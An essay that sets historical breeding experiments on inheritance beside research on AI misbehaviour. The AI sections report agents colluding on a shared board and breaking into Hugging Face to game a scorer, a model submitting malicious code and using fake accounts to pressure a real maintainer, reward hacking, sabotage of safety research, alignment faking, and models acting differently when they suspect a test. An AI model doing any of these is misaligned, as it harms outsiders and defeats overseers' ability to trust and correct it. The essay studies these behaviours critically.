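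The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" when a swan was in view, and some of her trainers took this for an invented name. But she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, was optimistic at first, but when he reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made.

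Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in work on scheming. Researchers relied on anecdotes, described outputs in words that already implied a mind, and often had no theory precise enough to establish what would count as evidence against scheming. Many studies also lacked a control condition, so readers could not tell whether the model would have acted the same way without the supposed motive.

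The way researchers find cases also affects what those cases can show. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran simulations with models from six developers to "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment", meaning harmful independent action by the models. This is a sensible way to find out what can go wrong, but the cases it produces cannot show what is typical, just as a museum's row of the largest species from each period cannot show how large most species were.

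Consistent behaviour across altered scenarios is more than an anecdote, and in principle this is a sound reply to Summerfield and colleagues. If a model keeps reaching the same outcome after researchers change the wording and the obstacles, it probably has a goal. But a habit can also survive a change of wording, so the most important cases are those where a blocked model finds another route.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

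Also in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of hidden data, the "flag", as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, although they did not intend this.

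The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack.

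Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they did not need the attack to get the answers. They held back from using the flags because they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. (OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.) Before the attack, most of the activity on the board went into finding a way past this imagined scorer, and the agents searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. METR therefore concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer.

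This is better evidence than the break-in alone, because the investigators asked what the agents already had and what they were still looking for. The agents also tried several ways to reach the same end, working on substituting easier targets, altering the records of their work and tampering with the grading. A goal of getting a passing score would explain this, whereas a fixed habit would not. One leading coordinator also seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when the agents it had sent there found no link to their own tasks, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

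Misreading the instructions explains little of the agents' behaviour. Under the instructions, only the specified flaw would count, and the agents discussed this rule at length. They also recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. However, they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

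A drive for self-preservation also fits the behaviour poorly, since some agents volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs. But the agents that recruited them looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressured those whose records already contained an illegitimate flag, so many of the volunteers had little to lose.

The investigators could not establish where the goal came from. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so nobody could rerun it with one fact changed, and its training was outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour. The goal could plausibly have come from rewarded persistence, especially since the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. It may also have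 come from imitation, since one agent reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD!", which sounds like something from an internet forum.

The choice of cases also limits the conclusions. OpenAI found most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active there joined the attack, but those agents had already begun to cheat together, so the rate can't be generalized to the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. In addition, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so the motives in its summaries may be more coherent than the real ones.

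### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

UK AISI had an advantage over METR because its researchers could still run the model. Mythos 5's task had been to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted the malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

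Creating fake accounts is deceptive, but it doesn't show why the model did it. The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have mistaken a real maintainer for part of the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent "understood it was taking real world action". They ran an experiment instead of naming a motive.

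Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the model from the point where it was about to submit the code. On long tasks the software regularly replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary, then added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no added details to all 16, using a simulated internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

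With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

A mistake about the facts cannot explain this behaviour, since the model could draw the right conclusion from the same summary when someone asked. Unclear instructions explain part of the behaviour, because explicitly banning the attack stopped it in most cases. That effect also makes it unlikely that the model had a drive to attack for its own sake. But the model still attacked in three runs despite the ban, and even without the ban it could state that the attack was out of scope.

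When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant proved the person was fake, although many real programmers keep such files. Sometimes it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the attack would have been acceptable if that were true. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them.

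The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence for this as indirect. Other cases fit this account. Anthropic found a similar bias toward treating targets as simulated in separate incidents where faulty test setups had connected Claude models to the real internet. It had also reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, sometimes took concerning actions "to work around obstacles to task success".

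Imitation could still explain some of this. Mythos 5 argued that the exercise's designers must have planted the maintainer's profile as a clue, which is how a player reasons in a puzzle where everything is there for a purpose. To distinguish imitation from a drive to complete tasks, researchers could put the same obstacle and stranger into ordinary office work, where nobody expects planted clues. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only cybersecurity challenges and do not claim that their findings extend further.

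### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the same researchers wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model keeps failing to reach a permitted target. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. When it did not, they classified the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
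|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | practical barriers |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | practical barriers |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

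The attack rate rises steadily across the OpenAI models, but among the Anthropic models it rises to 60% and then falls almost to zero. Looking only at the OpenAI models and attributing the rise to a growing drive would repeat the mistake of the old horse series. The rise may also partly reflect greater ability. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mainly because it predicted practical difficulties, so its zero is poor evidence of restraint. If a more capable model can overcome those difficulties, its attack rate may rise even if its goals are the same.

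The fall among the later Anthropic models is also hard to interpret. They often said that someone might be testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Better training may have made the later models safer, or they may just behave well when they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought the whole situation was a game. Even so, the attacks were outside its instructions.

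The reply to Summerfield and colleagues has some force in the case of Mythos 5. The model attempted delivery in most runs across very different scenarios, and when several routes were blocked, it kept looking for another in its reasoning. This is good evidence that it had the goal of completing the challenge within each run, but weaker evidence of a drive, which should also appear in unrelated kinds of task. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that models cheated in all of UK AISI's cyber capability evaluations, but even this broad finding comes from a single field. Finding out whether the behaviour arose because training rewarded persistence would require an experiment on the training itself.

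## Breeding experiments on inherited effort and on the power of selection

By the 1880s, biologists needed breeding experiments. Mice, beans and rats breed quickly, so an experimenter could decide what happened to the parents and soon count what appeared in the young. Such experiments could test both the neo-Lamarckian claim that the effects of effort are inherited and Eimer's claim that selection cannot create anything new.

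Lamarck explained the swan's long neck by generations of reaching for food at the bottom of the water. He thought each generation stretched its neck a little and passed some of the gain to its young, which carried it further. Biologists agreed that exercise enlarges a muscle, but they disputed whether a parent's exercise also gives its young larger muscles at birth.

### Weismann's germ cells and docked mice

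Darwin thought such inheritance was probable, and so did Weismann for a long time. Weismann came to reject it after he distinguished the *germ cells*, which give rise to eggs and sperm, from the rest of the body. On his theory, heredity runs from germ cell to germ cell, and the rest of the body is a side branch that dies with the individual.

In *Essays Upon Heredity and Kindred Biological Problems* (English edition, 1889), Weismann used a scar to show what the inheritance of acquired characters would require. Germ cells contain no skin, so the wound would have to alter them in exactly the way that, many stages later in the embryo's development, kept the skin from forming normally in one particular place. Weismann could not conceive of a mechanism that would do this, though he admitted he could not strictly prove it impossible. He also pointed out that some instincts cannot come from inherited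 practice, because the animal uses them only once in its life.

Weismann thought the only direct evidence that acquired traits are inherited was a collection of stories about injuries. In one, a cow lost a horn and had a calf with an abnormal horn. Eimer emphasized some kittens with stunted tails whose mother had reportedly lost hers under a cart, but nobody could confirm the accident, and some cats are born with stunted tails. When tailless kittens kept turning up in Waldkirch, a small town in the Black Forest, Weismann learned that a clergyman there had married an Englishwoman who owned a male Manx cat, a tailless breed.

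On 17 October 1887 Weismann cut off the tails of seven female and five male white mice and let them breed. He then cut off the tails of some of their young and bred from those, repeating this until he had five generations of docked parents. By January 1889 these generations had produced, in order, 333, 237, 152, 138 and 41 young, or 901 altogether. A newborn mouse's tail is normally 10.5 to 12 millimetres long, and none of the 901 had a shorter one.

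Weismann acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out an effect that took a hundred generations to appear, just as wild pansies planted in garden soil look unchanged at first and only later begin to vary. But the stories he was testing involved a single injury to one parent that showed up in the next generation. If that could happen, it should have happened at least once among 901 young whose parents had both lost their tails. He also cited a breed of sheep whose tails farmers had docked for about a century without a tailless lamb being born.

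Neo-Lamarckians replied that mutilation is not effort. In their theory, an animal responds to a need and its young inherit the response, but a mouse makes no such response when somebody cuts off its tail. This was a fair reply, and Weismann himself wrote that the question was not settled "simply because the transmission of mutilations may be dismissed". He argued instead that inherited effort was an unnecessary assumption. If the wind explains the movement of a distant ship with its sails up, nobody should assume that the ship also has an engine. This argument works only if selection can explain the facts, which his opponents doubted.

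Some neo-Lamarckian explanations failed without an experiment. Cope and other American palaeontologists attributed the shapes of mammals' teeth to the pressure and friction of chewing. Edward Poulton, one of the editors of Weismann's essays, replied that a tooth has its shape before it cuts the gum, and that chewing can only wear it away. The Americans were therefore assuming that offspring inherited changes no parent could have acquired.

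### McDougall's rats and the Melbourne control line

Weismann doubted that anyone could test by experiment whether the effects of use are inherited. McDougall, who believed that purpose was a real cause in nature, found a way in 1920 by choosing a trait that rats acquire through their own efforts.

McDougall put each rat into the middle of three parallel channels of water. The rat swam to the far end, where the channels met, and came back along the left or right channel to a ramp out of the water. A lamp lit one of the two ramps, sometimes the left and sometimes the right, and the lit ramp gave the rat an electric shock. The rat had to learn to choose the dim ramp, whichever side it was on. McDougall counted how many shocks each rat received before it learned this, then bred from the trained rats and trained their young in the same way. Over 32 generations the number of errors fell progressively.

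McDougall had considered whether the rats improved because quick learners were leaving more young, but the improvement continued when he deliberately bred from slow learners. He also trained some rats of untrained ancestry, but he did not breed a line of them alongside the others under the same conditions. Without this *control line*, anything that changed in the laboratory over the years could have caused the trend. Francis Crew in Edinburgh repeated the experiment for 18 generations and found no improvement.

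A group at the University of Melbourne continued much longer. Agar, Drummond and colleagues (1954) reported the outcome in *Fourth (Final) Report on a Test of McDougall's Lamarckian Experiment*, in the *Journal of Experimental Biology*, after 20 years, 50 generations and 4,654 rats. They divided the descendants of a single pair into two lines and trained every parent in one of them. In the control line, they bred each generation from untrained litters and trained other litters that did not breed. They could thus compare each generation of the trained line with rats of the same stock that faced the same task and differed only in having untrained ancestors. To avoid favoring quick learners, they mated the rats without regard to their scores, and only after even the slowest had learned.

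The trained line at first reproduced McDougall's result. Errors fell fairly regularly for 16 generations, rose slightly for four, and fell again until generation 28. But the control line improved too. Both lines got worse over the next eight generations, stayed poor until about generation 40, and improved again. The rats of the last six generations made about as many errors as those of generations 13 to 16, and by then the controls were generally doing better than the trained line.

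In the middle of the experiment, between about generations 12 and 28, the trained rats consistently did better than the controls. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that training had a small inherited effect, as McDougall claimed. But *Third Report on a Test of McDougall's Lamarckian Experiment* (Agar, Drummond and Tiegs, 1948) reports that the lines had also come to differ in coat pattern and body size, presumably through mutations. At 26 days old, the trained rats were about 13 grams heavier. A mutation that affected learning could have spread through one line in the same way and looked exactly like an inherited effect of training.

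The researchers therefore split each line in two from generation 41. If trained ancestry mattered, both trained sublines should have outperformed both control sublines. The sublines showed no sign of diverging in learning speed, and the difference in body size had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

Agar and colleagues thought both lines had improved and declined together mainly because the health of the colony rose and fell over several generations at a time, for no apparent reason. McDougall had noticed similar "waves of decline of vigour" among his own rats. Weaker rats learned faster because they swam slowly and hesitantly, which gave them more time to see where the light was. In generation 17, rats trained during a mite infestation averaged 3.29 on a ten-class scale of errors. Rats born after the researchers had controlled the mites and changed the diet averaged 6.40.

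The researchers had not kept proper health records, so they used fertility as a substitute. Over the first 40 generations, the more fertile one generation was, the more errors the next one made, with a correlation of about 0.4 in each line. They found no significant correlation in the control sublines of the last ten generations, so the health explanation is plausible but not certain. The case against McDougall does not depend on it, because rats whose ancestors had never been in the tank improved equally.

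The most notorious neo-Lamarckian experiment involved the midwife toad, which normally mates on land. Paul Kammerer in Vienna kept some in hot conditions that drove them to mate in water. Many male frogs and toads that mate in water have dark, rough pads on their hands for gripping the female, and Kammerer reported that his midwife toads developed such pads within a few generations and passed them on. In 1926 the American zoologist G. K. Noble examined the last preserved specimen and found injected ink where the pads should have been. Kammerer denied responsibility and killed himself within two months. Nobody has established who injected the ink. Even real pads would have been weak evidence that acquired traits are inherited, because few eggs laid in water survived and Kammerer's method therefore also selected strongly among the toads.

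### Whether selection can produce anything new

The failure of these experiments weakened neo-Lamarckism but did not answer Eimer's complaint that selection cannot create anything new. For some years, the best experiment on that point seemed to support him.

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen worked with beans, which normally fertilise themselves. After several generations of self-fertilisation, the descendants of one plant are almost identical genetically, and Johannsen called such a family a *pure line*. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, he began with 5,000 seeds and planted 25 of the smallest, 25 of the largest and 100 of average weight. Selecting for size in this mixed stock raised or lowered the offspring's average weight. But when he selected in 1902 among the offspring of a single plant, the average did not change.

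Seeds within a pure line still differ in weight because a seed's position in the pod and on the plant affects how much nourishment it gets, but the plant does not pass these differences on. According to the university teaching site LON-CAPA, Johannsen bred from the lightest and heaviest seeds of pure lines for several generations without any effect, which led him to coin the words *genotype*, for what an organism inherits, and *phenotype*, for how it turns out.

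Many biologists concluded that selection only sorts existing types. It had picked out heavier lines from a mixture that already contained them, and it could do nothing once a single line remained. This is correct for a pure line over a few generations. But Johannsen had chosen beans because they do not mix their genes. In most animals, every mating combines genes from two parents, so offspring can have combinations that neither parent had.

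William Castle of Harvard studied selection in one such animal, the hooded rat, which is white with a dark head and a dark stripe along its back. A single recessive gene distinguishes hooded rats from the evenly coloured wild rat, but the size of the dark area varies widely. Castle graded each rat on a scale where higher numbers meant more pigment and negative numbers meant a mostly white rat. He then bred the darkest rats together in one series and the whitest in another.

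Castle (1919), in *Studies of Heredity in Rabbits, Rats, and Mice*, reported that 20 generations had raised the average of the dark series from 2.05 to 4.61. The white series' average had fallen from −1.00 to −2.70 in 17 generations and then stayed near that level for four more. Its rats still differed from one another as much as before, so the series had not run out of variation. But they had become so sickly that Castle had to use nearly every survivor as a parent, which left him little room to select.

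Selection had clearly shifted the rats' coat pattern a long way, but Castle and his critics disagreed about how. Castle believed that selection had gradually altered the hooded gene itself. His critics thought the gene had stayed the same and that selection had accumulated many other genes with small effects on the pattern.

Crosses with wild rats could show whether selection had changed the hooded gene or accumulated other genes. The hooded gene is recessive, so when a hooded rat mates with a wild one, none of the young are hooded. When these young mate with each other, about a quarter of their offspring are hooded. These hooded grandchildren have the hooded gene from the selected race, but on average half of their other genes come from wild rats. A second cross with wild rats raises that share to three quarters, and a third raises it to seven eighths. The dark and white races should stay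 different throughout if the hooded gene had changed, but the difference should fade if it came from other genes, because wild genes would replace them.

| Hooded rats | Average grade, dark race | Average grade, white race |
|---|---|---|
| Before crossing | 3.75 | −2.54 |
| After one cross with wild rats | 3.17 | −0.38 |
| After two crosses | 3.34 | 1.01 |
| After three crosses | 3.04 | 2.55 |

The races started more than six grades apart and ended about half a grade apart. The last figure for the dark race comes from only 19 rats, but the white race's final average comes from more than 100. The white race's steady climb is hard to explain if the hooded gene had changed. Castle accepted that the change was "more largely due to residual heredity", meaning the rats' other genes. He also noted that his critics had been wrong to deny that gradual selection could permanently change a race.

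Both conclusions matter for Eimer's argument. Suppose that ten genes each darken a rat slightly and that each is present in one rat in ten. If they occur independently, a rat with all ten will be born about once in ten billion births. If selection spreads each gene to nine rats in ten, about one rat in three will have all ten. Selection has created none of the genes, but it has made common a combination that would otherwise practically never occur. Population geneticists later worked out how quickly this can happen.

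### Whether mutations answer a need

Castle's crosses did not show where new genetic variants come from. A neo-Lamarckian could still hold that organisms under pressure produce the variants they need, in which case selection would play only a small part in adaptation. This idea lasted longest among people who studied bacteria, which seemed to adapt to almost anything.

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, began with a familiar observation. When a virus attacks a cloudy culture of bacteria, the cells die and the liquid clears within hours. Later it often turns cloudy again with bacteria that resist the virus, and their descendants usually stay resistant even without the virus. Contact with the virus might have made a few cells resistant, or a few cells might have mutated earlier by chance and survived while the virus killed the rest.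 Either way, the experimenter sees resistant cells only after adding the virus, so observing one culture cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück realised that the two explanations predict different amounts of variation between cultures. They grew many small cultures separately, starting each from so few cells that almost certainly none were resistant. They then spread each grown culture on a plate with the virus and counted the resistant colonies.

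Suppose first that the virus induces resistance, that each culture has 100 million cells, and that each cell has a one in ten million chance of becoming resistant on contact. The average culture will then have ten resistant cells. Because resistance is rare and the cells respond independently, the variance of the counts (their average squared distance from the mean) should equal the mean. Here both would be 10, so nearly all the cultures would have between about 4 and 16 resistant cells.

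If the mutations happen earlier, while the culture is growing, the number of resistant cells depends on when they occur. A cell that mutates in the last round of division leaves one resistant cell on the plate, while one that mutates three rounds earlier leaves eight, because its descendants have doubled three times.

Suppose that an average of one mutation per culture occurs in the last round of division. Three rounds earlier there were an eighth as many cells, so that round has an average of one eighth of a mutation, but each mutation leaves eight resistant cells. Each round therefore adds one resistant cell to the mean. A round's contribution to the variance, however, is the expected number of mutations times the square of the number of cells each one leaves. The last round contributes 1 × 1², or 1, the earlier one contributes 1/8 × 8², or 8, and a round ten divisions before the last contributes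 1,024. Rare early mutations therefore make the variance far larger than the mean, because most cultures have few resistant cells and an occasional culture has a great many.

In one experiment, 11 of 20 cultures had no resistant bacteria, six had between one and six, and the other three had 35, 64 and 107. The mean was 11.35 and the variance was roughly 700, more than 60 times as large. If contact with the virus had induced the resistance, only about one culture in 85,000 would have had no resistant bacteria at that mean. Luria and Delbrück also took ten samples from a single large culture to check that their counting method was not causing the spread. Those counts ranged from 13 to 26, and their variance was close to their mean.

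Joshua and Esther Lederberg confirmed the conclusion more directly in 1952. They pressed velvet onto a plate of bacterial colonies and used it to print copies onto several plates containing the virus. Resistant colonies appeared at the same positions on the copies, so the resistant cells must have been present on the original plate, which the virus had never touched.

### The challenge from starving bacteria

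*The Origin of Mutants* (1988), by John Cairns and two colleagues, objected that the classic experiment could not have detected cells producing useful mutations in response to the virus. The virus kills sensitive cells almost at once, so a cell that needed time to produce such a mutation would die first.

Cairns used starvation, which is slower. His team spread bacteria that could not digest the sugar lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The bacteria survived without growing, and over the following days new colonies that could digest lactose kept appearing. The team found no similar increase in mutations in a different gene, where a change would not have helped. They suggested that cells might have some way of choosing which mutations to make.

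The crucial evidence was the apparent absence of useless mutations, but this turned out not to be a general finding. In 1997, Patricia Foster's and Susan Rosenberg's laboratories both reported that, in the strain that became standard for this research, mutations also accumulated in genes where they brought no benefit. Some starving cells make more errors when copying or repairing their DNA, and these errors occur both where they help the cell and where they don't.

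John Roth and Dan Andersson also proposed that the faulty lactose gene in that strain still works slightly, so a cell that happens to have extra copies of it can grow a little. As the cell's descendants multiply, so do the copies, which gives more chances for one to mutate into a working gene. Researchers still disagree about how much each process contributes. But in both accounts the useful mutations come from ordinary errors followed by selection, although stress can raise the number of errors.

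Bacteria have one mechanism that resembles what the neo-Lamarckians were looking for. In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues showed that some bacteria insert a short piece of an attacking virus's DNA into their own, which makes them and their descendants resistant to that virus. Biologists later adapted this system, called CRISPR, for editing genes. So an acquired character can be inherited when a cell has machinery that writes the relevant information into its DNA. Weismann was right to demand such machinery, and no one has found any that would let a rat pass on what it learned in a tank.

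### Two errors in testable form

McDougall inferred from a trend across generations that the effects of training were inherited, but he had no control line for comparison. If trained ancestry improves performance, trained lines should outperform untreated lines that are otherwise the same, and this gap should appear in several independent pairs of lines. Several pairs are needed because any two lines kept apart will come to differ by chance, as the Melbourne rats did in body size. For the same reason, a comparison between AI models trained with and without a particular reward needs several models in each group.

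The other error is to assume that organisms inherit whatever a process makes them practise or rewards them for. Robert Tryon bred rats for making few errors in a maze and obtained a "bright" strain and a "dull" one. Agar and colleagues recount a later analysis, which found that the bright rats relied on spatial cues and the dull ones on visual cues. So although the experiment sounds like selection for intelligence, Tryon had selected for low error scores, and the rats had inherited a way of solving mazes. The dull strain would probably have learned quickly in McDougall's tank, where the rats had to respond to a light.

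Changing the task can expose this error. Suppose an experimenter had electrified the dim ramp instead of the lit one. If McDougall's rats had inherited an aversion to the lit ramp, they should have learned this reversed task more slowly than the controls, because the aversion would have led them to the shock. If they had inherited only a slower way of swimming that gave them time to look around, they should have learned it faster than the controls.

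Unlike an animal, a neural network has no separate germ line. Gradient descent changes the same weights that produce the network's behaviour, and later training starts from the changed weights. Weismann's barrier therefore does not apply, and practice has a lasting effect. But rewarding a network for finishing tasks need not give it the goal of finishing them. The network could instead become sensitive to some cue that usually accompanies success, like the cues that Tryon's rats relied on.

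## Training experiments that test what a reward instills

A network that learned a simple video game made much the same substitution as Tryon's rats. In the game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, usually passing the coin on the way.

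The researchers called this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it to pursue a goal other than the one the reward represented. The reward was correct, but in every training level, running right and reaching the coin earned the same 10 points. The reward therefore could not favour either goal, and inductive bias determined which one the agents learned.

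To check this, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some levels and changing nothing else. Moving it in 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

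*CoinRun* (2023) describes a trained agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a program that chose at random among three rightward moves, which got it in 55.50%. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the random program as a baseline, the agent's score would look like a moderate interest in coins.

These agents may not have had a goal at all, since a habit of moving right would explain their behavior in CoinRun equally well. The behavior of agents in another of the games is harder to explain that way. They earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys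 were worthless.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

A language model can connect a lesson with far more than a game-playing agent can. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small specialised dataset. The dataset paired programming requests with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for, without mentioning them. The training used the next-word loss rather than a reward. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*.

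They also trained models on two comparison datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second is the more revealing control because the loss favoured exactly the same code as in the insecure-code dataset. If training simply put the content of its examples into the network, the reason for the request should not have mattered.

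The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the familiar figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models that anyone can download. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings. For an opening about a betrayal of trust, a model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

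Only two of the 12 models showed a clear difference in both runs, and three more did in only one. The two were among the largest, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest the effect requires a large model. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley's team found some of its strongest effects in a Qwen coding model with only 32 billion weights. The comparison with secure code is the right one, but two runs are too few to distinguish a modest effect from chance differences between networks.

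The researchers also saved copies of the models during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had acquired an average of 93% of their skill at writing insecure code before the misalignment became detectable. A smaller change in character may have begun earlier, but the skill doesn't require the full change.

Nobody has established why training a model on one behavior changes others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes three proposals: that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, that the model picks up the intent implied by the examples, and that the cause lies in the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat the model as a person, and instead examines how similar the training data are to what the model already represents.

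One odd result suggests that a model can become misaligned without harmful training examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. It became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The link between bad taste and bad conduct must have come from the network, since it wasn't in the examples.

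### Cheating in reinforcement learning

People choose the examples used in fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning a flawed scorer may give high scores to attempts that nobody wanted. *Reward hacking* means exploiting such a flaw to get a high score instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that exits before the tests run, so that no test can fail.

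In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this habit could lead to other misbehavior. They told models about possible hacks, in prompts or specially written documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept their training while reasoning about harmful goals. Anthropic's tasks and Claude's weights are private, so outsiders could not rerun the experiment and had to build their own version.

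In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did so at UK AISI with four open models. Their comparison models went through the same kind of reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. This is the right control, because reinforcement learning might change a model's behaviour even if the model never cheats. One comparison model did drift slightly towards misalignment.

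The results were uneven. In one test, the model played a trading assistant that could get its own role expanded by framing a human colleague for a violation. After learning about the hacks from documents, the small model Olmo 7B did this 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another. Its averages across all the tests were only 12.8% and 10.0%, and the increase was not clearly significant because of the drift in the comparison model. A larger Olmo model averaged only about 6%, but that increase was significant. In a third version of the experiment, which used both documents and prompts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B ended up less misaligned than its comparison model.

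Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and only cheating would pass. They ran each condition four or five times and trained additional models with the loopholes closed. Misalignment rose as models began to cheat, but it did not rise in models that never learned to cheat, even when the loopholes were open. This is one of the better-controlled studies, though it covers only one model and one set of tasks.

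These studies show that learning to cheat can cause wider misconduct, but often does not. The reward was for passing tests and did not cover behaviour towards colleagues or safety research, so a model that behaves worse in those settings must be generalising from something about how it earned the reward.

### The same training under another instruction

If that is right, changing the apparent meaning of an act should change what the model learns from it. *Inoculation prompting* tests this. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They then remove the instruction and see how the model behaves.

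Tan and colleagues began with a harmless example, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model went on to use both in unrelated conversations. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples, the resulting model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though still often in capitals. Adding an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

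Their explanation is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. If we treat the choice of language as a single prediction, the loss is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, and the instruction makes the push towards Spanish roughly ten times weaker. The model already produces Spanish when told to, so gradient descent does little to make it a general habit.

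The method also worked on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and the models still learned to write insecure code. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, misaligned answers in one smaller model fell from about 20% to 3%.

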